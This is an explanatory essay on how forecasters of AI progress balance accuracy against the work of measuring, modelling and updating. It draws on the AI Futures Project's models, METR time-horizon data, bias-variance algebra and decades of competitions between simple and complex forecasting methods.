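# The trade-off between accuracy and upkeep cost in forecasts of AI progress

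## What a forecast of AI progress contains and what it costs

A forecast of AI progress estimates when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how able they will be by some date. Governments and companies plan around such estimates, and the people who make them often work in small groups. One such group is the AI Futures Project, best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the group's forecast that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They explained that the revision was late because two other publications had taken up their time, and because changes to a model take time to implement and document.

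A team forecasting AI progress has to decide which quantities to measure, how many causes of progress to model, and how often to redo the work. Measuring, modeling and updating all draw on the same working hours. Spending more hours doesn't reliably improve accuracy, because each cause added to a model requires more estimates, and a bad estimate can do more harm than leaving the cause out. Statisticians treat this as a trade-off between bias and variance.

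### From a target to a date

The parts of a forecast are easiest to see in a single example, the forecast of when AI will take over all the coding at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) set out a computer model for predicting this date, and the group has since revised the model.

The target is a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. A leading AI company has one when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because a preference is too loose for a computer model, the group also defines the Automated Coder as an AI that, if placed in the present day with 5% of a company's computing power, would get as much coding done alone as the company's human coders would without any AI. The milestone leaves out research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, so a company could have an Automated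 Coder and still depend on its human researchers.

The wording of a target can move the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, a similar-sounding target, was 2116. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, warned in an older review of published timelines that definitions of the target vary between forecasts, and that averages across them need extra caution.

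A forecast also contains a data series. The December 2025 model used time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI system can complete and which the non-profit evaluator METR publishes for successive systems. The simplest way to get a date from this series is to extend the curve at its past rate until it reaches the task length an Automated Coder would have to manage. The AI Futures Project starts with this extrapolation and then adds factors that could change that rate. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the one before.

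These causes need parameters, the numbers that go into the model. The group says that data support only some of its values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. A single guess can greatly change the forecast. Thomas Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that one parameter, for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. To reflect this uncertainty, the group runs its model many times with different values and gets a range of dates.

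Last, the forecasters add judgement. With Eli Lifland's parameter values, the model gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations, and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. He trusted his instinct because he had made a similar correction to the group's previous model and, by December 2025, thought it had been right. A year and a half is still a large adjustment to make without an equation. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved about as far at the next revision, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

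### The measures and their gaps

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled humans take to finish it. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Some forecasters prefer the 80% time horizon, which is shorter. The measure leaves out most work whose success is hard to check, including much research.

Analysts disagree about how much this omission matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at about 20 times those on METR's tasks, and horizons on ordinary internal tasks at AI companies at a half or a third of METR's. Ramez Naam finds a far wider gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates from figures released by OpenAI and Google that their AI systems reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes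 respectively, 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark results suggest. The two analyses use different success rates and data, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain a tenfold disagreement. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of them had AI models design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

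The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per AI model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b the difficulty of the benchmark, α_b a slope, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark gets 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. What a single number leaves out is specialisation: several Claude models did better than the fit implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, and Google's Gemini models tended the other way.

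Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company doubles its training computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold. Measuring the efficiency gain requires a test of whether two models are equally capable, which the definition doesn't specify. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default. The project treats ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute.

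Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers; at an uplift of 2 they finish in a day what used to take two. It leaves out everything that a researcher does besides coding. METR (2026), in a July note on researcher uplift, shows how much this can matter with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, which takes research output to be

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

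Here q_n is the amount of code, q_o the amount of other work, and β the share of time that researchers spend on code. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, research output is multiplied by M^β. With M = 8 and half the time spent coding, output rises to about 2.8 times its original level. The formula assumes that extra code can partly substitute for other work. If it can't substitute at all, output rises to less than 1.8 times its original level.

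### Scoring a forecast

The error in a forecast date is a number of years, but for quantities that grow exponentially, doublings are a better unit. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome. A forecast of 8 hours is two doublings too high if the outcome is 2 hours, and so is a forecast of 40 hours if the outcome is 10. On this scale, Naam's factor of 33 is about five doublings, and a hundredfold error is a little under seven.

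A forecast's error can be converted between a ratio and a length of time. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 100 is off by about 27 months. An error that sounds huge as a ratio can therefore be one that most people would forgive in a date. But the conversion holds only while the time horizon keeps doubling at that pace, and Naam's main complaint is that it doesn't on real work.

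The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own work in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August 2026, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts put the probability that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November at less than 4%. By their reading, a METR study of the AI company Anthropic then implied a factor of 1.7. On that reading, a forecast of 4% scores (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

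However, the outcome is uncertain. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the true figure is at the low end of that range, the event did not happen, and the 4% forecast scores 0.0016, which is nearly perfect.

One bad score also does not show that a forecaster is unreliable, because events with a 4% chance happen about once in 25 times. The relevant property is calibration, which means that about 4% of the events a forecaster gives a 4% chance occur, and likewise for every other probability. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of these among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

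Forecasts for distant dates make the shortage worse. Kwa's model gives a 300- to 3,000-fold rise in research output by 2035, and nobody can score that before 2035. Forecasts the AI Futures Project has made since August 2026 may be impossible to score even after their dates pass, because they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, those forecasts can't be scored as right or wrong.

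Forecasters use several substitutes in the meantime. One is the backtest, in which they give a model only data from before a past date and compare its output with what happened next. Kwa wanted to run one but concluded that it was probably not feasible, because his model is about AI automating AI research and there was hardly any of that before 2025 to test it on.

Another option is to grade the early steps of a long forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the scenario, published in April 2025, coding is fully automated about 1.75 years later. At 75% of the predicted pace, that would take about 2.33 years, until mid-2027. This calculation assumes that progress will stay at the same percentage of the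 predicted pace, and there is no particular reason why it should.

Forecasters also look for agreement between methods. Kokotajlo grew somewhat more confident in August 2026 when three ways of estimating the Automated Coder's arrival gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than a score because the same person chose the parameters for all three.

### Where the hours go

Building a model can take little time. Kwa spent about 15 hours on his, including the write-up. Measurement tends to take more work and money, because METR has to design tasks and pay people to complete them. Kokotajlo noted in 2025 that this expense grows exponentially along with the length of the tasks, and he feared that METR would have more or less given up by 2027. METR has not given up, but its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,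 2026) reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

In a February update on its coding uplift study, METR (2026) reports that developers increasingly decline to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Both effects exclude the cases where AI helps most, so the study probably understates the uplift.

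Polling people takes less work than a detailed assessment, but the results are less useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up as high as 12 times in informal polls. METR dismissed the answers as very weak evidence. METR's own assessment of the company, which produced the estimate of 1.3 to 3 times, took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and required access to internal data and staff.

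Updating the forecast with new data and checking it also take work. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, the group discovered that the previous version contained a bug and ignored diminishing returns to software research. Correcting these errors accounted for a large share of the changes to this part of the model, which together moved the date for full coding automation by about two years. Documentation can also reveal errors. The group's supplementary notes had implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

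Forecasts also take effort to understand. Kwa, who had summarized the AI Futures Model, found the model very complex. In a comment on the December 2025 post, a partner in a European venture fund complained that well-educated friends gave up on the group's work almost at once because of the acronyms.

The trade-off can now take a compact form. Write d for the design of a forecast, meaning its measures, its causes and its schedule of revisions. The best design has the smallest value of

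expected loss from the errors of d + w × h(d)

where h(d) is the hours of work that the design requires, readers' hours included, and w is the value of an hour. Another hour is worth spending only if it lowers the expected loss by more than w. Revision enters on both sides, because a stale forecast adds error and a new one adds hours.

How much a forecast's errors matter depends on the decision it informs. Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A planner who only needs to know that much has little use for a more detailed model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect such systems in 2027 and therefore call for an urgent pause or slowdown. For that purpose, an error of one year is serious.

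### Three meanings of "simple"

People who recommend a simple forecast may mean that it is easy to use, has few parameters, or takes few hours of work. A forecast often has one of these properties without the others. ECI gives the user one number per AI model, but the published fit has about 250 parameters: a capability for each of 179 models, plus a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. The fit takes a few seconds to compute and uses scores from tests that people had already run. A time horizon is also one number and is easier to explain, but each extension of the series to longer tasks is costly.

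The same goes for whole models. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and anyone can change them on a website without understanding the equations. The group's shortcut for coding uplift has only three parameters, and a reader can work through it in a minute. But one of them is the present level of uplift, which METR has struggled to measure. Kwa's model has eight parameters and took 15 hours, partly because he could borrow the structure and many of the values from people who had already spent far longer.

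## Theory: when added detail reduces error and when it increases it

The trade-off between bias and variance follows from a short piece of algebra, which splits the expected error of a forecast into separate parts.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that the quantity to forecast is Y = f + ε. Here f is the level that the underlying trend will have reached by the target date, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The forecaster computes a forecast F from past data. Those data contain noise too, so with different luck F would have been a different number. Write F̄ for the average of F over all the data sets that luck could have produced. Then

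Y − F = ε + (f − F̄) + (F̄ − F)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because f − F̄ is a fixed number, ε and F̄ − F each have mean zero, and the noise in the future outcome is independent of the noise in the past data. That leaves the formula on which Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, bases the difference between explaining and predicting:

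E(Y − F)² = (f − F̄)² + E(F − F̄)² + σ²

or, in words, squared bias plus variance plus noise.

Bias is the error that would remain if the forecaster repeated the exercise many times with fresh data and averaged the results. Most of it is structural error, which comes from the form of the model, such as a missing cause or a straight line fitted to a curved trend. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), an overview of machine-learning theory, separates this misspecification bias from in-class bias, which arises when the fitting method on average misses the best answer that the form allows. Variance is how much the forecast changes from one sample of data to another. Noise is scatter in the outcome itself, which no forecast can remove.

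Many parameters in models of AI progress are guesses, not estimates from data. The algebra still holds if F̄ is the average over the guesses that equally well-informed forecasters would have made. Variance is then the disagreement among those forecasters, and bias is the error they share.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials, curves that become more flexible as their degree rises, to random samples of 30 observations. Each higher degree fitted the sample more closely, but error on new observations was lowest at degree 4 and rose on either side. They then invented a temperature series whose true curve had degree 3. A degree-2 polynomial predicted it better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10 polynomial could match the true curve's shape. Both tests predicted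 temperatures within the sampled period. Flexible curves do even worse beyond that period, where forecasts have to go.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show that a simple method can predict better than a more flexible one, even when effort is not a constraint. Simple methods are usually defended as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy. But the temperature curves in their example took almost no effort to fit, and the more flexible ones still predicted worse. A team with unlimited time would therefore still have reason to stop adding detail at some point.

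The point at which added detail starts to increase error depends on the amount of data. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains that as observations accumulate, the variance of a complex model shrinks while the bias of a simple model remains, so the complex model eventually predicts better. With few observations, the simple model predicts better, sometimes by a wide margin. In the linear models that *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* analyses, variance is infinite when the number of parameters is one below or one above the number of observations. That overview is mainly about models with many more parameters than observations, which can predict well again. Their success depends on algorithms that choose among the many possible fits, so it is of little help to someone setting parameters by hand for a dozen data points.

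### A line and a quadratic

Suppose a forecaster has ten quarterly observations of some measure of AI ability, on a log scale where one unit is one doubling. Each observation has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, a factor of about 1.4. The forecaster wants to predict the underlying level four quarters after the last observation.

Number the quarters 1 to 10 and let x be the distance from their midpoint, 5.5. The target then lies at x = 8.5. The standard error of a fitted straight line at that point is

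0.5 × √(1/10 + 8.5²/82.5) ≈ 0.49 doublings

where 82.5 is the sum of x² over the ten quarters. The 1/10 reflects uncertainty about the average level. The other term reflects uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further ahead the target is.

A quadratic adds a term c(x² − 8.25), where c is the curvature and 8.25 is the average of x². Subtracting that average keeps the new term from disturbing the estimates of level and slope. The sum of (x² − 8.25)² over the ten quarters is 528, so the standard error of c is 0.5/√528, or about 0.022 doublings per quarter squared. At the target the new term equals 64c, which turns that small uncertainty into about 1.4 doublings. Together with the uncertainty of the line, this gives the quadratic a standard error of

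√(0.49² + 1.39²) ≈ 1.48 doublings

which is three times that of the line. If the measure doubles every four months, the line's standard error amounts to about two months and the quadratic's to about six.

If the trend really curves, a straight line is biased and misses by 64c on average. The quadratic therefore has the lower expected squared error only if (64c)² is greater than the variance that estimating c adds, which is 64² times the squared standard error of c. The 64² cancels, so the quadratic is better only if the true curvature exceeds the standard error of c, 0.022. Curvature of that size would bias the straight line by about 1.4 doublings at the target. Because the horizon cancels, the threshold is the same for forecasts one quarter and ten years ahead, although the wrong choice adds far more error at ten years.

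Shmueli gives the general rule for linear regression, due to Wu, Harris and McAuley. A model that leaves out q true causes predicts better than the full model when

qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

The right-hand side is the variation in the data that only the omitted causes explain. With one omitted cause, the rule reduces to the comparison above. Leaving out a true cause therefore reduces error when the data are noisy or few, or when the cause has a small effect, has varied little, or has moved together with causes already in the model. Most data series on AI progress meet several of these conditions.

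With a curvature of 0.022 and an average doubling time of four months, the doubling time would shorten from about 5.4 months at the first observation to 3.2 at the last. Yet over the ten quarters the curve would differ from a straight line by at most 0.26 doublings, half the noise in a single observation. A standard significance test would detect the curvature about one time in six, so the forecaster could easily miss an acceleration that would make next year's forecast wrong by more than a factor of two.

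A forecaster can also estimate the curvature and use only half of the estimate. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) at the target, in doublings, excluding noise in the outcome itself.

| True curvature | Straight line | Half the estimated curvature | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| 0.022 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 1.48 |
| 0.044 | 2.83 | 1.63 | 1.48 |

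Halving the estimate is never far from the best choice in these four cases, which makes it attractive to someone who doesn't know how much the trend curves. Statisticians call reducing an estimate in this way shrinkage. The forecasters who pull a model's output partway back towards their own expectations do something similar, but without a formula for how far to pull.

A forecaster who uses the data to choose between the line and the quadratic can mistake noise for curvature. Even when the trend is perfectly straight, the estimated curvature exceeds its standard error about a third of the time. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, explain why such a choice adds flexibility that the final model doesn't show. Degrees of freedom measure how strongly fitted values follow the individual data points, and a regression on one variable normally has one. A statistician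 who tries two such regressions and keeps the better one has used more than one degree of freedom, though the published model still has a single parameter. Likewise, a forecaster who tries five curves and reports the best has used more flexibility than the final equation shows.

### Errors in a product of factors

Forecasters often break a quantity into factors and multiply their estimates. Effective compute is one such product. Say that an estimate is "uncertain by a factor of 3" if the truth lies between a third of it and three times it about two times in three. On a log scale a product becomes a sum, and the variances of independent errors add. A product of k factors, each uncertain by a factor u, is then uncertain by

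u^√k

Suppose a forecast multiplies four independent estimates. If each is uncertain by a factor of 3, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3² = 9, so a direct estimate of the whole that is uncertain by a factor of 5 is better. If evidence narrows the uncertainty of each estimate to a factor of 1.8, the product is uncertain by a factor of only about 3.2, which is better than the direct estimate. The two methods are equally uncertain when each of the four estimates is uncertain by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Splitting a quantity into parts therefore reduces error when the parts are much easier to estimate than the whole, but splitting it into four parts that are each only a little easier to estimate increases error.

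If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the exponent becomes √(k(1 + (k − 1)ρ)). A correlation of roughly 0.3 is enough to cancel the advantage of the detailed estimate. At 0.5, the four factors of 1.8 combine to about 6.4, so the direct estimate is better. In the worst case, when the errors are perfectly correlated, four factors of 3 combine to 81. Negative correlations reduce the combined error, because a high guess for one quantity offsets a low guess for another. Errors in AI forecasts are probably positively correlated, since someone who is generally optimistic about AI will tend to guess high on computing power, algorithms and automation alike.

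In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested when splitting an estimate into components makes it more accurate. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and had them estimate ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the United States in a year. Some people guessed each total directly, and others estimated components that were multiplied to give the total. For car accidents, the direct guesses were typically off by a factor of 93, and the multiplied estimates by a factor of 1.9. Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities.

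Splitting an estimate into factors tended to increase error for small quantities. Direct guesses at yearly immigration from Argentina were wrong by a factor of 4.9, and the factored estimates by 47. People disagreed about each part of that calculation as much as they disagreed about the total, so multiplying the parts compounded the error. For large quantities, MacGregor and Armstrong had expected people to guess too low, and half or more of the guesses for car accidents were far too low. Splitting can remove that bias. These quantities were facts from an almanac, though, and a forecaster of AI can't look up the factors afterwards to learn which case applied.

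Larger models add interactions, where the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. *Mind the hubris* (2022) argues that this is why more detailed models tend to give more uncertain estimates. It represents the possible settings of k parameters as a cube with k dimensions. As k grows, a larger share of the cube's volume lies in its corners, where several parameters are extreme at once. The largest circle that fits in a square leaves 21% of the area in the corners, while the largest ball that fits in a ten-dimensional cube leaves over 99% of the volume there. If the parameters interact, settings in those corners can produce extreme outputs. A modeler who can do only a few runs misses these settings and reports a range that is too narrow.

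The geometry doesn't prove that detailed models are less accurate, because a wider range can reflect the uncertainty more accurately. A forecaster who extends a straight line and ignores a possible slowdown will report a narrow range. Adding an uncertain parameter for the slowdown widens that range without making the central forecast any worse. Comparing a detailed model with a simpler one therefore requires comparing their errors rather than the widths of their ranges.

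### When a cause is worth modeling

As with curvature, adding a cause to a forecast reduces error when the correction it brings is larger than the uncertainty of that correction. *Models and numbers* (2021) states that added detail doesn't guarantee more reliability unless the added processes are "essential, well understood, and reliably estimated". It also reports a conjecture by O'Neill that some intermediate level of complexity gives the lowest error. The case for going beyond the trend is strong in three situations.

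One is that a known cause is about to change. A trend extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the past will go on at the same pace. Computing power drove much of the growth in time horizons, and it may not keep growing as fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model for this case. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that progress in algorithms depends on the computing power available for experiments. Both the time horizon and the use of computing power had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From these premises they derive that the two growth rates are proportional:

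future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put OpenAI's projected spending on computing power into this equation, and the forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay was seven years. They call the scenario mainly illustrative, and the spending projections date from 2025, so the size of the delay is more useful than either date.

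Correcting a forecast for a slowdown in computing power growth adds little variance, because it requires only one ratio from past data and a projection of computing power. If a slowdown is coming, the correction removes a large bias. With a doubling time of four months, halving the growth rate means 1.5 fewer doublings in the first year alone. But in the projection that Whitfill and colleagues used, computing power grows at close to its past rate until about 2028. The correction therefore removes almost no bias from a forecast for 2027 and still adds uncertainty, though it may be the most important part of a model that forecasts 2033.

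The evidence for the proportionality is decent but limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training computation but share algorithms. On a log scale, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its computation. They noticed some flattening at the top and don't consider the test decisive.

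A bigger worry is that the equation assumes computing power is the bottleneck in research, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more computing power. That feedback is central to the AI Futures Model. Suppose that over some period a slowdown in computing power removes 1.5 doublings and automated research adds 1. A straight line that ignores both effects is too high by 0.5 doublings, while a model that includes only the slowdown is too low by 1. Including the slowdown doubles the bias even though its size is estimated correctly. Simple trends sometimes do well because their omissions offset each other, and correcting only one omission removes that offset.

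Some trends have to bend. The share of research tasks that AI can do, for example, cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through past shares must eventually fail. When the ceiling is known, the forecaster can account for the bend without an extra parameter by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the share. METR's simpler timelines model uses a logistic curve because it is the simplest function that stays between 0 and 1. When the ceiling is unknown, the forecaster may be certain that the trend will bend but have no useful estimate of when. A quantity on a logistic curve that has reached a twentieth of its ceiling is still growing at 95% of its original rate, and noise of half a doubling would hide the difference completely. In that case, a curve with a guessed ceiling mostly reproduces the guess, and a straight line is safer for the next year or two.

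Detail is hardest to avoid when forecasting the effects of a policy. A trend extrapolation has no term for a limit on computing power, so a government considering one can't use it to predict the effect. Computing power and research staff have grown together for years, so past data can't easily separate their effects. That is the usual statistical reason for leaving one of them out, and it works for a forecast that assumes both will keep growing. It can mislead when a policy restricts chips but not hiring, because the two may no longer grow together. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to their model and find that their main equation still holds if staff growth slows along with computing power. If staff growth doesn't slow, the effect of the restriction depends on how much labour contributes, which can't be determined from the trend data.

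Estimates of a policy's effect can be more precise than forecasts of dates, because the modeler can run the same parameter values with and without the policy, and errors common to both runs largely cancel. If the forecast dates with and without the policy each have a standard deviation of five years, and their correlation is 0.98, the difference between them has a standard deviation of one year. So a model that can't date an event precisely can still give a useful estimate of how long a policy would delay it. Structural error cancels less reliably, because a model with the wrong mechanism can give the wrong delay in every pair of runs.

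Modelers in older fields have come to similar views. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) recommends using models to find conclusions that hold across many possible futures, rather than to predict one. It grants that complexity can reveal surprising behaviour and make a model more realistic, but it also lists drawbacks that the bias-variance formula omits: data entry errors, bugs, results that are harder to interpret, and computing time that limits how many scenarios a team can try. More data would not have averaged away a bug like the one the AI Futures Project found in its earlier model, because such a bug isn't sampling noise.

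### Choosing what to work on next

Once a model exists, its makers have to decide which parameter to study. The obvious candidate is the one that moves the output most, but that ignores what the study would achieve. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, offer a better measure. For a model that estimates some output α, the value of learning a parameter φ exactly is the expected fall in variance:

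var(α) − E[var(α | φ)]

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes this quantity as the maximum expected benefit from further research on the parameter. Real studies fall short of the maximum. For a study that yields data y, the expected fall is var(α) − E[var(α | y)], and a team with a fixed number of hours can divide it by the hours that the study takes. If the output responds to a parameter roughly in proportion, with sensitivity s, and the study reduces the parameter's variance from v to v′ in h hours, the value per hour is

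s²(v − v′) / h

In a hypothetical forecast of a date, the variance is 5 square years, of which parameter A contributes 4 and parameter B contributes 1. Studying A would take 200 hours and remove a tenth of its contribution, reducing the variance by 0.4, or 0.002 per hour. Studying B would take 20 hours and remove half of its contribution, reducing the variance by 0.5, or 0.025 per hour. An hour spent on B would therefore reduce the variance about 12 times as much as an hour spent on A, even though A contributes four times as much variance.

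Jackson and colleagues estimated how much extra data would reduce uncertainty in a model of HIV infection among men in London who have sex with men. Most of the uncertainty about diagnosed infections came from a few parameters that would be hard to measure directly, such as the proportion of infections that doctors had diagnosed. For undiagnosed infections, one version of the model relied on a clinic survey of only 85 men. Another 500 participants would have cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 3,280 people to 2,184. Perfect knowledge of what the survey measures would have cut it to 1,801, so those 500 would achieve about 80% of the possible reduction in variance, and further participants would add little. If each participant cost £17 and reducing the standard deviation by 500 people were worth £5,000, the best number of extra participants would be 166.

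Some parameters of AI forecasts can be studied now. Kwa's note for METR suggests several ways to estimate how much AI research is already automated, such as asking employees or running randomized trials. His suggestions for estimating how fast automation rises with capability include repeated trials over several years and comparisons between older and newer AI models. A team might do better to estimate the present level of automation, even if it cares more about the speed.

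Waiting can also reduce error. In the ten-quarter example, curvature accounts for nearly 90% of the variance of the quadratic forecast. Taking twice as many measurements over the same period would lower the standard error of the curvature estimate from 0.022 to about 0.017. Waiting for four more quarterly observations would lower it to 0.009 with only the usual upkeep. Waiting doesn't help with next year's forecast, but for a forecast that reaches into the 2030s, it is better than rushing to take more measurements now. Other parameters aren't worth studying because nobody would act differently on the answer.

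The calculation covers only the uncertainty that a model includes. The main version of the HIV model made strong assumptions about men who had not been tested, and estimated 804 undiagnosed infections, with a standard deviation of 320. Without those assumptions and the clinic records that depended on them, the estimate was 5,149. Enlarging the clinic survey to any realistic size appeared nearly worthless under the strong assumptions, but was one of the best things the researchers could have paid for if those assumptions were wrong.

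## Competitions between simple and complex forecasting methods

The algebra shows that added detail can increase error, but not how often it does in practice. Researchers have tested this since the 1960s by giving simple and complex methods the same past data and comparing their errors on later data. The best-known summary of these tests strongly favours simple methods, but its definition of "simple" has little to do with cost.

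### A review of 97 comparisons

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, looked for studies comparing simple and complex methods. They searched the internet by keyword, followed up references in key papers and wrote to other researchers. They looked hardest for cases where complexity had helped. They also emailed 27 of the researchers they cited to check that their paper described the findings correctly, and 21 replied.

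The search produced 97 comparisons in 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% larger errors on average. The difference was about the same whether forecasts were based on judgement, past trends or causes.

Green and Armstrong call a forecast simple if its users can understand and explain the method, how the model represents what people already know, how its parts fit together, and how the forecast helps with a decision. Neither the number of variables nor the effort of building the model matters. One of their examples is Andreas Graefe's forecast of US presidential elections, which gave equal weight to all 27 variables from nine existing regression models. It counts as simple because an equally weighted sum is easy to follow, and it had 48% less error than a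 typical one of the nine models.

The 27% therefore doesn't measure how extra work affects accuracy. Green and Armstrong point out that a simple method can take more work than a complex one, because experts may need a lot of time to work out from earlier research which causes matter, while running complex statistics on a large database takes little effort. Their result is a reason for caution about AI forecasts that readers can't follow, and the AI Futures Model may be one, given Thomas Kwa's difficulty with it. Their result doesn't show that a forecast made in fewer hours would be more accurate.

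J. Scott Armstrong's earlier reviews are closer to the question of cost. Armstrong (1978), in *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, defined complexity by features such as the number of variables and equations. Of the 21 econometricians he surveyed, 72% believed that complex methods forecast better. He found 11 direct tests, of which seven favoured the simpler method and four the more complex one. Most of these tests compared equal weights with weights estimated by regression, so they covered one narrow kind of complexity.

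Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, reviewed 39 studies comparing simple and sophisticated methods of forecasting a series from its own past values. The difference in accuracy was negligible in 21 studies, the sophisticated method did better in 11, and the simple one did better in seven. He then discounted six of the 11. Other researchers had challenged three of them, and in the other three the winning method was exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values that gives the most weight to recent ones. Forecasters already had this method before 1960, so discounting it made sense for Armstrong's question of whether newer methods had helped. Discounting all six studies changed the count from 11 to 7 in favour of sophisticated methods to 7 to 5 in favour of simple ones. By 2015, he and Green were counting exponential smoothing as simple.

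### The objections and the replies

Green and Armstrong chose the studies and rated the methods themselves, and neither was a neutral judge. As Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) note in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Armstrong had argued since at least 1974 that simple methods work best. In his 1978 review of complexity, two assistants who didn't know his hypothesis repeated the ratings for most of the studies, but the 2015 ratings rest on Green and Armstrong's own judgement. When they asked colleagues for counterexamples, most suggestions were about models with many variables, which their definition excluded.

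Green and Armstrong call their assessments "crude" and don't claim that the review is comprehensive or the 27% definitive. They put their ratings online so that others could check them, along with a statement from two researchers who disagreed with their interpretation of a study of neural networks. They also argue that journals prefer complex methods, so published studies should be biased against simple ones. That is a fair answer to concerns about which studies were available to review, but it doesn't address concerns about how Green and Armstrong rated them.

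*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) proposes that forecasters be conservative and gives 28 guidelines, such as reducing trends when the situation is uncertain. Fildes and Petropoulos accept the rule for the average case but offer two counterexamples.

One study compared standard methods on 998 monthly series from one of the Makridakis competitions. ARIMA, a family of models that predict each value from recent values and recent errors, came second on almost every type of series. On series where the ranking of methods was stable over time, it did about 35% better than simpler methods such as exponential smoothing. The study also forecast petrol prices from four variables. Giving the variables equal weights generally did worse than regression, especially with more data and at longer horizons. The two were comparable only with the shortest sample, 24 months, where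 equal weights did slightly better up to six months ahead and 5.9% worse after that.

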